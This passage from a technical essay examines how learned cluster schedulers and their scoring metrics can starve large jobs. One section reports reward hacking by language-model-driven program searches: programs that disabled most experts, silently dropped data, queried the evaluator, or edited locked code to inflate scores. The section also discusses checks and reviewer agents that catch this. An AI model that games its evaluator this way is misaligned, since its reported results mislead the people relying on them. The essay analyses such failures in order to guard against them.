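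That tuned rule gave each job a share of the executors proportional to its total work raised to a power, α. Mao and colleagues tried 41 values of α from −2 to 2 in each experiment and kept the one with the lowest mean completion time. The best value was usually close to −1, which gives a job with ten times the work of another a tenth as many executors. Tuning a single number for the mean therefore also produces a strong preference for small jobs. The preference comes from the objective, and Decima learned a more effective way to act on it.

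### Unused memory

In another set of experiments, tasks needed memory as well as a processor. Mao and colleagues took a log of about 20,000 jobs from a production cluster at Alibaba, trained Decima on the first half and tested it in simulation on the rest. Executors came in four memory sizes, and a task could run in any executor with enough memory.

When the right-sized executors ran out, Decima put small jobs into oversized ones, leaving part of the memory unused. For the smallest fifth of jobs, it used 39 per cent more of the largest executors than Graphene*, the best hand-written rule in this test. The original Tetris packing rule wasted the least memory, and Decima came within 4 to 13 per cent of that. In return, Decima's mean completion time was 52 per cent lower than Tetris's.

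Mao and colleagues justify the trade by saying that small jobs occupy the oversized executors only briefly and contribute more to the average. The first reason is good whatever the operator's goals are, but the second assumes that the goal is to lower the average. An owner who had bought the extra memory for a few very large jobs might not share that goal. Still, 4 to 13 per cent is a modest sacrifice for halving the mean, and many owners would knowingly accept it.

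### A different goal

Mao and colleagues also trained Decima to minimise the makespan of a batch. Because only the last job's finish time counted, this version did not prioritise finishing other jobs early. It left many of them unfinished until near the end and then completed them together, which gave it more work to choose from throughout and raised the cluster's utilisation.

The learning method was the same, so the difference came from the objective. When Decima is trained to minimise mean completion time, it finishes small jobs quickly, which leaves fewer jobs to fill the machines later in the batch. This lower utilisation is part of what it gives up to lower the mean.

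### When jobs of every size finish sooner

The Alibaba experiment also provides the best evidence that a learned scheduler can lower the average without slowing large jobs. Mao and colleagues grouped the jobs by total work and compared their completion times under Decima and Graphene*. Decima was faster in every group, though small jobs gained most, and its overall mean was 32 per cent lower.

This is possible because the older rule left room for improvement. Decima borrowed oversized executors, using processors that a stricter match of memory to tasks would have left idle in busy periods. This cleared the queue faster, so large jobs had less competition. SRPT can help nearly every job on a single machine for a similar reason.

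Graphene* is a strong baseline for average completion time, because Mao and colleagues tuned its settings for performance. It is less useful for judging how large jobs were treated, since it divided executors by the same kind of weighted rule that had favoured small jobs in the Spark test. Large jobs may therefore already have been getting less than an equal share under Graphene*. A group-by-group comparison with equal sharing would better show whether they lost anything. The group averages could also hide a few jobs that did very badly.

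Mao and colleagues say that Decima's design did not include fairness as an objective, and they leave a reward based on the 90th percentile to future work. Under some training set-ups, Decima starved large jobs. On the evidence they published, a learned scheduler can reduce the mean completion time without making large jobs slower on average than under a good hand-written rule, but these averages do not show how the worst-affected jobs fared.

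### Schedulers of 2025 and 2026

More recent learned schedulers handle larger clusters, often of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Researchers still tend to report an average first, but the other results they publish vary considerably.

*Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (Dongare, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes RLTune, which learns the order of jobs and leaves their placement to a conventional optimiser. Its reward is the difference between its own score and that of an ordinary rule on the same batch of 256 jobs. On a log from the Helios GPU clusters, RLTune cut the mean completion time from 2.9 hours under first come, first served to 2.1 hours. The evaluation's four measures are waiting time, completion time, slowdown and utilisation, all reported as averages. Dongare, Khan and colleagues promise "fair" management of workloads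 in the abstract, but none of these measures covers fairness between users.

Even those four measures show signs of a trade-off. RLTune's mean wait was 24 per cent lower than that of QSSF, a scheduler that predicts job lengths from past jobs. But the same table lists RLTune's GPU utilisation as 4.07, against 4.72 for QSSF, which contradicts the text's claim of an improvement on all four measures. RLTune usually matched or raised utilisation elsewhere in the evaluation, so the lower figure may be a quirk of one workload or an error in the table.

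Later systems also adopt the measures of earlier ones. *Grounding Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies in Network Control* (2025) adapts a language model to several control tasks, including Spark scheduling. Its training examples for scheduling are decisions made by Decima, and its metric is completion time, "following the literature". If Decima's decisions favour small jobs but use memory less efficiently, a model that imitates them well will do the same, even though no one chose that tradeoff again.

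#### Results by job size

*MARS* (2026) gives the clearest recent account of who gains and who loses. It compares a learned scheduler with WFP, the rule in production use, on workloads from two supercomputers, Theta and Polaris. In the common version of WFP that Dongare and colleagues list, a job's priority grows with the cube of the ratio of its wait to its running time, multiplied by the resources it requests. Large jobs therefore start with an advantage.

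| Change in mean wait, against WFP | Theta | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Small jobs | −78.9% | −48.2% |
| Medium jobs | −83.2% | −63.8% |

Large jobs also did better than under WFP, but lowering the average made the tail worse for the very largest. A single average would have shown only the improvement. Like DeepRM, this scheduler left machines idle on purpose, but often for the opposite reason, to make room for large jobs. It let machines drain, keeping them empty as they came free until there was enough room in one place. The larger a job was, the more likely it was to start after such a drain. Learning from a reward based on waiting does not always produce a policy that neglects large jobs, and here it evidently helped them a good deal.

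*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) also measures how evenly a policy serves requests of different sizes and how many of the large requests it serves effectively. In its results, ordinary shortest job first allocated 98.5 per cent of the GPUs, but 47.7 per cent of the occupancy counted as ineffective, and effective coverage of large requests was only 40.2 per cent. This suggests that the allocation rate, the usual measure of utilisation, can also be a poor proxy.

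#### Fairness, energy and value

Some designers add a second goal to the reward. *A Reinforcement Learning-Driven Task Scheduling Algorithm for Multi-Tenant Distributed Systems* (2025) describes a scheduler for machines that several customers share, with fairness as an explicit part of its reward. The paper reports that the scheduler had better average latency, utilisation and fairness than the methods it was compared with. This is encouraging, but a fairness score is itself a kind of average, so it can be good even when a few waits are very long.

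*Decentralized Task Scheduling in Distributed Systems* (2026) shows why it helps to publish several measures together. Its learned scheduler had a mean completion time of 30.8 seconds, against 36.5 seconds for random assignment, a weak baseline. A hand-written rule called Priority-MinMin completed only 28 per cent of the tasks, yet it seemed to do remarkably well on energy. Anyone who looked only at the energy chart would have picked it, although it did the least work of any scheduler. The problem was visible in its throughput, which was about 105 tasks per 1,000 seconds, against 425 for the learned scheduler.

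Schedulers that do not minimise a mean can also hold back capacity. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to accept or reject each task on arrival so as to maximise the total value of completed tasks. It may reject a low-value task even when there is room for it, in case a more valuable one arrives. In one simulated test, it achieved 97.8 per cent of an upper bound on total value, against 89.0 per cent for first come, first served. This system holds resources for valuable jobs, whereas a DeepRM policy holds them for short ones, so which jobs are turned away depends on the objective. Long tasks are still at a disadvantage, because the network is designed so that reporting a longer duration can never improve a task's chance of acceptance. This is meant to remove any reason to exaggerate.

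#### What the tail costs

Two recent schedulers that involve no learning give a sense of scale, because their designers published the tail or the worst case as well as the mean. *Nalar* (2026) is a system for managing applications built from several AI agents. When its developers added a hand-written approximation of SRPT, the mean completion time fell by just over 2.4 per cent, but the 95th percentile rose by 3.3 per cent. Few users would probably want that exchange. A rule that put the longest jobs first cut the makespan by 5.8 per cent but raised the 95th percentile by 2.6 per cent.

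But a scheduler can improve both the mean and the tail. *OAK* (Alibab, 2026) describes a scheduler for AI training that gives priority to jobs with a long total wait and accounts more carefully for time lost to restarts. In simulations of a 12-GPU cluster with frequent failures, it reduced the mean completion time by 34 to 58 per cent and the maximum by 58 to 76 per cent, compared with the scheduler it was built on. Most of the gain seems to come from the better accounting, which alone produced improvements of similar size. As with Decima on the Alibaba log, removing waste helped the slowest jobs too.

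Many schedulers rely on a prediction of how long each job will run, and developers usually judge a predictor by its average accuracy over jobs, which also counts each job once. In *TARE*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this can mislead when a few jobs use most of the resources. On three datasets, the prediction methods looked fairly similar by the ordinary average. Weighting jobs by the resources they used separated the methods more clearly, and showed that the running times users request were a strong guide for the largest jobs. Xiao and colleagues then used those requests for the top tenth of jobs by estimated resource use and a learned predictor for the rest. In replays of four production queues, treating large jobs separately in this way cut the mean wait across all jobs by up to 8 per cent.

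#### Guarantees

Learned schedulers also often lack the formulas or proofs about completion times that come with many of the rules in the previous section, a loss that results tables don't show. *Carbon- and Precedence-Aware Scheduling for Data Processing Clusters* (2025) notes that learned schedulers have beaten default and hand-tuned rules on completion time, but that theoretical results about them have been hard to obtain. Without such results, the operator has to measure how long a large job might wait, and the test may miss rare combinations of jobs.

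*Learning to Score* (2026) keeps the existing scheduler because of concern about safety in production, and uses reinforcement learning only to tune the weights in its scoring functions. This makes the system's behaviour easier to inspect and rules out many strange policies, but it offers less protection against harm caused by the objective itself. In the Decima experiments, tuning a rule's single adjustable number to minimise average completion time was enough to give the largest jobs the fewest executors.

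## How can a score go wrong even when the objective is right?

Decima's designers wanted the lowest mean completion time on a cluster where jobs arrive continuously. They calculated its training score in finite simulations, and in one experiment each simulation contained only a single batch of jobs. Both set-ups could produce a scheduler that starved large jobs.

The starvation in the opening section had a different cause. Short jobs took up all of the machine's time, so running the long job could only raise the average completion time. But if a cluster has enough capacity for all its jobs, starving the large ones can make the average worse.

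### When the simulation stops

Mao and colleagues trained Decima in episodes, separate simulated runs that each start with an idle cluster. The first policies could not keep up with the arriving jobs, so in a long episode they would mostly have practised managing a backlog they could not clear. Mao and colleagues therefore kept early episodes short and made later ones longer.

The agent received no further penalty for jobs still waiting when an episode ended. If episodes ended at a predictable time, the agent could learn to predict the end and put off certain large jobs until then. This strategy is optimal over a fixed period, but a real cluster keeps running, and Mao and colleagues found that some jobs waited indefinitely.

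Suppose one machine runs one job at a time and cannot interrupt it. A 10-hour job is waiting at hour 0, and 1-hour jobs arrive at hours 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the short jobs need only half the machine's time. The score is the total time that all jobs spend in the system, measured in job-hours, and lower is better.

If scoring stops at hour 10 and the long job never starts, that job adds 10 job-hours to the total. The five short jobs add one each, so the total is 15. If the long job starts at once, it also adds 10, but the short jobs must wait for it. By hour 10 they have spent 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 hours in the system, so the total is 35. The long job finishes just as scoring stops, but its completion does not improve the score. The first schedule therefore scores better, even though it leaves the machine idle half the time while the long job waits.

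Without a cut-off, the machine works through the backlog left by the long job, and from hour 19 each short job starts as soon as it arrives. The delays to short jobs add up to 45 job-hours, and the long job's own 10 hours bring the total for running it to 55. Never starting the long job adds one job-hour every hour, without limit, so waiting is worse after hour 55.

A longer episode with a fixed end reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a 1,000-hour episode, the long job should start at hour 0. But if another 10-hour job arrives with fewer than 55 hours left, leaving it in the queue still gives the best score.

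### Why a random end helps

Mao and colleagues solved this by drawing the length of each episode from an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, which means the expected time remaining is the same however long an episode has already lasted. The agent therefore cannot tell when an episode is about to end, and putting off a job always risks being penalised for it for a long time.

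The average length still matters. The table gives the expected penalty for each choice in the example if scoring stops at a random time of this kind. It leaves out the one hour that each short job needs anyway.

| Average time until scoring stops | Start the long job at once | Never start it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 35 job-hours | 20 job-hours |
| 45 hours | 45 job-hours | 45 job-hours |
| 100 hours | 50 job-hours | 100 job-hours |

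When episodes are short, ending them at random still favours starving the long job. In the example, 45 hours covers only about 22 job arrivals. Decima's average episode grew during training to a few hundred arrivals, which would easily be long enough to avoid this.

Episodes that are long enough for a 10-hour job might not be long enough for a much larger one. If the waiting job needs 100 hours instead, running it adds 5,050 job-hours of delay, because it holds up more short jobs and holds each one up for longer. An episode would have to last thousands of hours before running the job improved the score. The largest jobs are also usually the rarest, so a designer who chooses an episode length to suit typical jobs can easily miss this problem.

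### Training on the wrong jobs

In a batch, large jobs that are put off still run once the short ones are done. When Mao and colleagues trained Decima only on batches, it learned to put off large jobs systematically. They then tested it with jobs arriving continuously. As the load rose, new jobs kept going ahead of the large ones, which starved. Above 65 per cent load, Decima's mean completion time was worse than that of the tuned hand-written rule.

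Training and the test used the same objective and differed only in the pattern of arrivals. This kind of failure is easier to notice than those in the previous section, because it shows up in the average the operator already watches. But it shows up only when the test resembles the real cluster, and a test on batches would have given the same policy a good score.

Smaller differences matter too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained Decima in four different ways, then tested each version on jobs that arrived every 45 seconds on average.

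| Scheduler | Mean completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Decima, trained on arrivals every 45 seconds | 65.4 |
| Decima, trained on mixed arrival rates and told the current rate | 76.6 |
| Decima, trained on mixed arrival rates | 82.3 |
| Best hand-written rule | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained on arrivals every 75 seconds | 104.8 |

Decima performed worse than the rule it was meant to replace when it was trained on a lighter workload than the one it was tested on. Training on a range of workloads recovered most of the lost performance, though Decima still did worse than when it was trained on the test workload itself. The reported spread around each figure was 24 to 38 seconds, so the order of the closer results is uncertain.

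A training score can also reflect luck. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a decision, heavy penalties follow however good the decision was. Mao and colleagues replayed the same sequence of arrivals in several episodes and compared each result with the average for that sequence, so the remaining differences came from the scheduler's choices. At loads above 75 per cent, this method roughly halved the trained scheduler's mean completion time.

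### Programs that a score selects

Researchers now also use language models to write scheduling and allocation code. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, describe the usual method, which is a loop:

1. A prompt gives the language model the problem and some earlier programs.
2. The model writes a new program or edits an old one.
3. An evaluator runs the program on a set of test workloads, usually in a simulator, and gives it a score.
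4. The system stores the program with its score and chooses some of the stored programs for the next prompt, generally favouring those with high scores.

Cheng and colleagues tried three open-source versions of this loop, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, on ten problems in computer systems. A typical run repeated the loop 100 times, took a few hours and cost no more than 30 dollars.

This process uses the score to choose which programs later ones build on. Unlike Decima's training, it doesn't change the neural network. If a fault happens to raise a program's score, later programs are likely to inherit it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that doesn't serve the true goal, and here it can start with an ordinary bug.

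Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems suit this method because answers are easy to check. For instance, it is easy to test whether a load balancer has scheduled every task it was given. Checking is easy once someone has thought of the test, but several of their own runs exploited the lack of a check that nobody had thought to write.

### Balance with most of the experts missing

One of the ten problems was to spread a language model's work evenly over many GPUs. The model was a mixture of experts, which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Heavily used experts need extra copies. The program decides how many copies each expert gets and which GPU holds each copy.

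Half of the score measured balance, defined as the average GPU load divided by the load on the busiest GPU. The other half measured how quickly the program worked out the arrangement. Balance is a sensible goal here because an overloaded GPU can hold up the rest.

One program achieved a high balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. The designers had assumed that the whole model would still run, so the evaluator did not check that it did. Cheng and colleagues then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

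Their final results for this problem include a real improvement. The best program matched the balance of a private implementation from a leading AI laboratory and found its arrangement in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for that implementation. The objective had been sound, but the evaluator needed one more condition.

### False savings on data transfers

Another problem, Cloudcast, was to find the cheapest way to copy data to several places across cloud providers. The language model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the routes. When Cheng and colleagues let it rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that appeared to cut the cost by 90 per cent because it failed to send some of the data.

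No valid program the search found was better than the algorithm that human researchers had published, which had a cost of 626 in the simulator. Cheng and colleagues tried each of the three loops with two language models, and the best combination averaged 690. Anyone who ranked the programs by score alone would have chosen the one that lost data over the published algorithm.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found a different exploit on the same problem, using the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their score was

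score = 1 / (1 + cost in dollars)

The best valid programs scored about 0.010, which corresponds to a cost of 99 dollars. Programs that exploited the evaluator typically scored above 0.015, which would correspond to a cost of less than 66 dollars. They tried to gain access to the evaluator and use it to compare options, rather than working out good routes from the information provided. Such a program would be of little use on a real network, which has no evaluator to consult.

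Sakarvadia and colleagues discovered this by reading the programs, and then excluded every result above 0.015. Such a limit is easy to apply, but it would also exclude a true breakthrough and let through an exploit that raised the score only a little. Because they applied it afterwards, it could not undo any influence the excluded programs had already had on the search.

### A missing line of code

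*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a case that looks more like a plain mistake. The programs in this search chose what to keep in a language model's cache when there wasn't room for everything. The cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed.

Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, exactly the same as a model that keeps its whole cache. The programs ignored the memory limit because they lacked the step that cuts the list of entries down to the permitted number, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. The researchers added a length check, restored the missing step and ran the full test again.

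This looks like an accident rather than a deliberate trick. A language model that writes hundreds of programs will sometimes leave out a line, and most omissions lower the score or stop the program from running, but this one raised the score. The exact match with the uncompressed model was a useful warning, because a program that discards much of the cache would normally lose at least a little accuracy.

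### Restricting edits

Cheng and colleagues recommend limiting which parts of the code the language model can change. They observed more frequent and subtler reward hacking when the model could rewrite whole files. Besides the program that lost data, they describe one that places AI models on GPUs. A rewrite had deleted the limit on GPU memory, and the program kept running after the resulting error. Limited edits would have left that part of the file unchanged. They advise starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

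But the limits have to be enforceable. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports a second failure, in which a program gained from a change to code that was supposed to be locked. The search used OpenEvolve, which lets researchers mark the part of a file that the model may edit. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when the model submitted small edits, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The researchers discarded the program from round 1,264 and reported one from round 1,073 instead.

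The check on the output would have caught the first cache failure. Restricting edits would not have prevented it, because the missing step belonged in the part the model was meant to write.

Locking the evaluator is not enough either. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's version of the loop, programs cannot modify the function that scores them, but Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) report in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* that some programs got high scores by returning output in a form that the function was not designed to handle. For a study with 11 mathematicians, who created more than 2,300 experiments, they added a quick trial run before each full search and an AI agent that checked each set-up for known patterns of reward hacking. This should save researchers from repeating old mistakes, but a list of known patterns helps less with a new exploit. Bäuerle and colleagues still list diagnosing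 reward hacks as one of the human experts' tasks.

### Varied tests

A program can also do well on the test workloads because it suits only those workloads, even if it doesn't exploit the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues studied this with the Can't Be Late problem, in which a program has to finish a job by a deadline as cheaply as possible, using spot instances where it can. Spot instances are cloud machines that cost 60 to 90 per cent less than normal ones but may disappear at any moment.

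When the tests contained only one pattern of spot availability, the resulting programs did worse on patterns they had not met. Including varied patterns reduced the problem. The amount of detail that the language model received about its results mattered too:

| Feedback to the language model | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst cases | 13.0% |
| Full breakdown for every case | 10.2% |

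Cheng and colleagues think the full breakdown led to programs that fitted the test cases too closely. Some detail about failures helps the search, but more detail also makes it easier to tailor code to the test cases.

They also had one of their clearest successes on this problem. Using GEPA with Gemini 3, they found a policy that cost 6 per cent less on average than the best published one. The published policy takes a spot instance whenever one is available, even if it is likely to disappear soon. The new one tracks how stable the supply has been and sometimes waits.

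Two features of the evaluation make the gain more believable. A program that missed any deadline was invalid, so it could not save money by finishing late. The search also used only 30 per cent of the cases for feedback, while the final figure covers the full set. However, the result depended heavily on the search method. Four of the six combinations of loop and language model produced programs that cost more on average than the published policy.

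Random variation in the evaluator is a problem here too, much as random arrivals were for Decima. A search that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to keep programs that scored well by chance. On a network-control problem with slightly random start times, two identical ShinkaEvolve runs finished 14.71 points apart. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing each program several times and using the median score.

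### A second reviewer

Another safeguard is to have a second AI agent review each program. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built this into a system called Vesper. After the evaluator scores a program, the second agent judges whether the program really solves the problem. If it decides the program does not, later programs cannot build on it.

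They tested Vesper on a geometry puzzle instead of an allocation problem. The task is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are a little above 2.63. Some runs also had access to a database of earlier attempts. The scores below are the best valid ones from two runs.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best score with reviewer | Best score without |
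|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the reviewer, the larger model's programs reached impossible scores of more than ten billion, while the smaller model's programs had no impossible scores. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more reward hacking and so need a reviewer more. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from only two models on one puzzle.

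The case for the reviewer itself is weaker. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the larger model's results, but the best score they reported did not improve. Reviewing also used part of the fixed budget, so the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. In the runs without a reviewer, Ishibashi and colleagues ignored any score above 3, and the best remaining score was at least as good as with the reviewer in every case.

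A simple limit worked well here because the exploits were blatant. Scheduling theory can supply similar limits. If a program for a single machine appears to have a lower mean completion time than shortest remaining processing time (SRPT), it must be benefiting from an error in the evaluator. For a cluster, no real schedule can beat SRPT's mean on an imaginary single machine with the same total capacity. A score below the limit proves that something is wrong, but a program that quietly drops a few large jobs could still score above it.

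## Would a different measure solve the problem?

The previous section dealt with a faulty score for a sound objective. When the objective itself neglects large jobs, an obvious repair is to replace mean completion time with another measure. Supercomputing researchers commonly use several, and which of two schedules is better can depend on the measure chosen.

### Two schedules under six measures

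Suppose two computers have four one-hour jobs and one four-hour job to run. All five are ready at noon, and each needs one computer. If the short jobs go first, the long job starts at 2 p.m. and runs while the other computer is idle. If the long job starts at noon, the short jobs run one after another on the other computer.

| | Short jobs first | Long job first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | **2.4 hours** | 2.8 hours |
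| Mean slowdown | **1.5** | 2.2 |
| Mean bounded slowdown | **1.5** | 2.2 |
| Makespan | 6 hours | **4 hours** |
| Utilisation | 67% | **100%** |
| Area-weighted response time | 3.75 hours | **3.25 hours** |

The better figure in each row is in bold. An operator could defend either schedule by choosing the measure afterwards.

#### Slowdown

Slowdown divides a job's completion time by its running time, on the assumption that somebody with a long job will accept a longer wait. DeepRM's designers chose slowdown because long jobs seem to weigh too heavily in the mean completion time, a reason that *Optimisation of job scheduling for supercomputers with burst buffers* (2021) also gives.

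Long jobs contribute many of the hours in the mean because they take hours to run even when they never wait. The scheduler can usually change only how long jobs wait, so serving short jobs first still lowers the mean.

Slowdown, which divides completion time by running time, strengthens the preference for short jobs. When a one-hour job moves ahead of an eight-hour job, the short job finishes eight hours sooner and the long job one hour later, so the gain in completion time is eight times the loss. The short job's slowdown falls by 8 and the long job's rises by 1/8, so the gain in slowdown is 64 times the loss.

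#### Bounded slowdown

Very short jobs can swamp an average of slowdowns. A job that waits an hour and then crashes after one second has a slowdown of 3,601. *Scheduling Beyond CPUs for HPC* (2020) deals with this by leaving abnormal jobs out of the average, since many of them end abruptly just after they start. A more common solution is to set a minimum running time, *k*:

bounded slowdown = max(1, *F* / max(*D*, *k*))

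Here *F* is the job's completion time and *D* is its running time. The threshold *k* is typically ten seconds. *RLScheduler* (2019), which describes a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, reports results with and without the threshold. The training curves had similar shapes, but the shortest jobs made the values larger when there was no threshold.

With a ten-second threshold, the crashed job counts as 360 instead of 3,601, but a ten-hour job would still have to wait about 150 days to add as much to the average. With a ten-minute threshold, it would have to wait only 50 hours, but then finishing a one-second job immediately scores no better than finishing it in ten minutes.

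Dongare and colleagues, who developed the GPU scheduler RLTune discussed earlier, say the measure balances the penalties for long-waiting and long-running jobs. But in *Metrics for Packing Efficiency and Fairness of HPC Cluster Batch Job Scheduling*, Goponenko, Lamar and colleagues call the threshold "a crude patch" and argue that the result still depends almost entirely on delays to small jobs. The arithmetic supports the second view, at least at the usual threshold.

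#### Makespan and utilisation

For a fixed batch, utilisation is the total work divided by the product of the number of computers and the makespan. Utilisation and makespan therefore always rank schedules in the same order, and both are best when every computer stays busy until the end.

Makespan and utilisation are much less informative when jobs arrive over weeks because, as Goponenko and colleagues point out, both then depend on when the last job finishes. If the last job in a month's log arrives on the final afternoon, most schedulers that keep up with the work will have nearly the same makespan, however long the jobs from the first week waited. Similarly, at a load of 80 per cent, any scheduler that keeps up will use about 80 per cent of the machine in the long run, whichever jobs it makes wait.

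#### Area-weighted response time

On a chart with time along the bottom and computers up the side, a job is a rectangle. Its area is the number of computers it uses, *r*, multiplied by its running time, *D*. Area-weighted response time is an average of completion times in which each job counts in proportion to its area:

area-weighted response time = Σ *rDF* / Σ *rD*

Suppose ten computers are free and two users each have ten computer-hours of work. One has a single job that needs all ten computers for an hour, and the other has ten one-hour jobs that need one computer each. Running the ten small jobs first gives a mean completion time of 1.09 hours, and running the large job first gives 1.91 hours. The area-weighted mean is 1.5 hours either way. Goponenko and colleagues use this example to argue that the ordinary mean scores one order better even when the value of the work gives no reason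 to.

The argument for the weights is that a job produces knowledge in proportion to the computing it needs, and that the knowledge becomes useful when the job ends. This assumes that all projects matter equally and that everyone's code is about equally efficient. When efficiency differs, a wasteful program gets more weight than an efficient one that produces the same answer.

The area-weighted figure improves only when the machine does some of its work earlier. Two schedules for the same jobs score the same if they keep the same number of computers busy at every moment, in whatever order the jobs run. This removes the reward for delaying large jobs, but the measure does not account for fairness between jobs. A one-hour job on one computer that waits 100 hours adds as much to the score as a one-hour job on 100 computers that waits one hour.

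### Feitelson's test of the tests

A disagreement between measures in a five-job example might not matter on a real machine. In *The Effect of Metrics and Workloads on the Evaluation of Computer Systems*, Feitelson (2003) tested how much such disagreements matter. He combined three schedulers with seven workloads and three levels of load. One combination of scheduler and workload did not work properly, and he scored the remaining 60 simulations on ten measures.

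Two of the schedulers used backfilling, which runs jobs roughly in order of arrival but lets a later job jump ahead if it fits in a gap. Under conservative backfilling, a job may jump ahead only if it delays none of the jobs it passes. Under EASY backfilling, it only has to avoid delaying the first job in the queue. The third scheduler used gang scheduling, which pauses running jobs and rotates between them so that short jobs don't have to wait for long ones to end.

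Measured by completion time or waiting time, gang scheduling was about as good as EASY backfilling on average. By all seven measures based on slowdown, it was significantly better. Feitelson also worked out how much of the variation in the 600 scores came from each factor. The choice of scheduler accounted for 3.2 per cent. The tendency of different measures to favour different schedulers accounted for 3.3 per cent, so the choice of measure had about as much influence on the comparison as the overall difference between the schedulers. The interaction between measures and workloads was larger still, at 6.4 per cent. (Most of the remaining variation reflects the fact that some measures, such as seconds of waiting, simply have larger values than others.)

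The two kinds of backfilling gave the most troubling result. The table shows them at 80 per cent load on the Jann model, a set of artificial jobs that imitates the log of a supercomputer called CTC. Short jobs are those that run for less than an hour.

| | Completion time, EASY | Completion time, conservative | Bounded slowdown, EASY | Bounded slowdown, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short jobs | 2.2 hours | **1.8 hours** | 143 | **109** |
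| Long jobs | **14.6 hours** | 18.1 hours | **1.85** | 2.32 |
| All jobs | **6.6 hours** | 7.6 hours | 93 | **71** |

Both measures favour conservative backfilling for short jobs and EASY for long jobs. They give different results only when Feitelson averages over all the jobs together. The largest values dominate an average, and these come from long jobs for completion time and from short jobs for slowdown. The overall winner therefore depends on which group the average gives more weight.

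On the real CTC log, EASY backfilling was better by both measures. Feitelson traced the difference to users' estimates of their jobs' running times, which were often wrong in the real log, while the model used exact times. Exact times left less room for backfilling under the conservative rule, so fewer long jobs jumped ahead and delayed short ones. When he replaced the real log's estimates with exact times, its short jobs also did better under the conservative rule. Removing features that seemed more important, such as the model's many jobs lasting only seconds, made little difference.

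Feitelson advised using all the relevant measures and all the available workloads, and investigating when they conflict. His study compared fixed schedulers, none of them tuned to any of the measures. The choice of measure matters more when a scheduler is trained on it, as the DeepRM experiment with two rewards suggests.

### Better scores, worse schedules

In *Qualitatively Analyzing Optimization Objectives in the Design of HPC Resource Manager*, Boëzennec, Dufossé and Pallez (2024) reproduced a recent, high-impact study that trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to schedule jobs on supercomputers. They also studied how running-time estimates affect scheduling results. Their experiments showed that a claimed percentage improvement over earlier work can hide serious problems, to the point that the results contradict the researchers' own goals.

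They call mean bounded slowdown and mean completion time "hazardous" when the analysis relies on the numbers alone. They object to treating a lower mean as sufficient evidence of a better schedule without examining how the scheduler achieved it.

Simulations by Goponenko and colleagues show that a much worse schedule can get a much better score. The researchers replayed logs from six supercomputers, each with 28,000 to 313,000 jobs, under several hand-written rules. Their baseline is a strict form of backfilling in which jobs keep their order of arrival and no job may delay an earlier one.

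They also designed a measure that takes fairness into account, called priority-weighted specific response time. It treats every job as a collection of tiny pieces of work. For each piece, *t* is the time from the job's submission until the machine does that piece. The measure is a weighted average of *t* in which pieces that waited longer count for more. In the version used here, the weight is *t*². If the machine does two equal pieces two hours after submission, the score is 2 hours. If it does one after an hour and the other after three, the plain average is still 2 hours, but the score rises to (1³ + 3³)/(1² + 3²) = 2.8 hours.

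The table gives results for a 128-processor machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with about 60,000 jobs over two years. The scheduler had access to the true running times. All figures are changes from the baseline, and lower is better.

| | Smallest area first | Largest area first | EASY, shortest jobs fill gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bounded slowdown | −77% | +366% | −15% |
| Mean completion time | +72% | +139% | −8% |
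| Area-weighted response time | +995% | −17% | +10% |
| Priority-weighted response time | +16,357% | +802% | +22% |

Serving the smallest jobs first did very well on the standard measure but nearly starved the large jobs. The smallest 80 per cent of jobs on this machine made up less than 5 per cent of the computing, while the largest 5 per cent made up more than half, so a rule can finish most jobs quickly while delaying most of the computing.

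Even the ordinary mean completion time got worse, although it usually improves when small jobs go first. Goponenko and colleagues attribute this to poor packing. Once the small jobs have run, the scheduler has little left to fill the gaps around the large ones, and the machine falls behind. On the other five logs, the mean improved by 17 to 47 per cent, while the area-weighted figure rose by 17 to 632 per cent.

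These results make it harder to interpret the headline numbers of learned schedulers. *SchedInspector batch job scheduling inspector using reinforcement learning* describes a program that checks another scheduler's decisions and sends some back to be tried again later. The program lowers mean bounded slowdown by up to 69 per cent, typically while reducing utilisation by less than 1 per cent. That may be a good trade, but the smallest-first rule lowered bounded slowdown by 69 to 92 per cent on the six logs without learning, though from a different baseline. A small loss of utilisation is also weak evidence that large jobs do not wait too long, because utilisation hardly depends on which jobs wait as long as the machine keeps up with the work submitted.

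#### Predictions that suit the score

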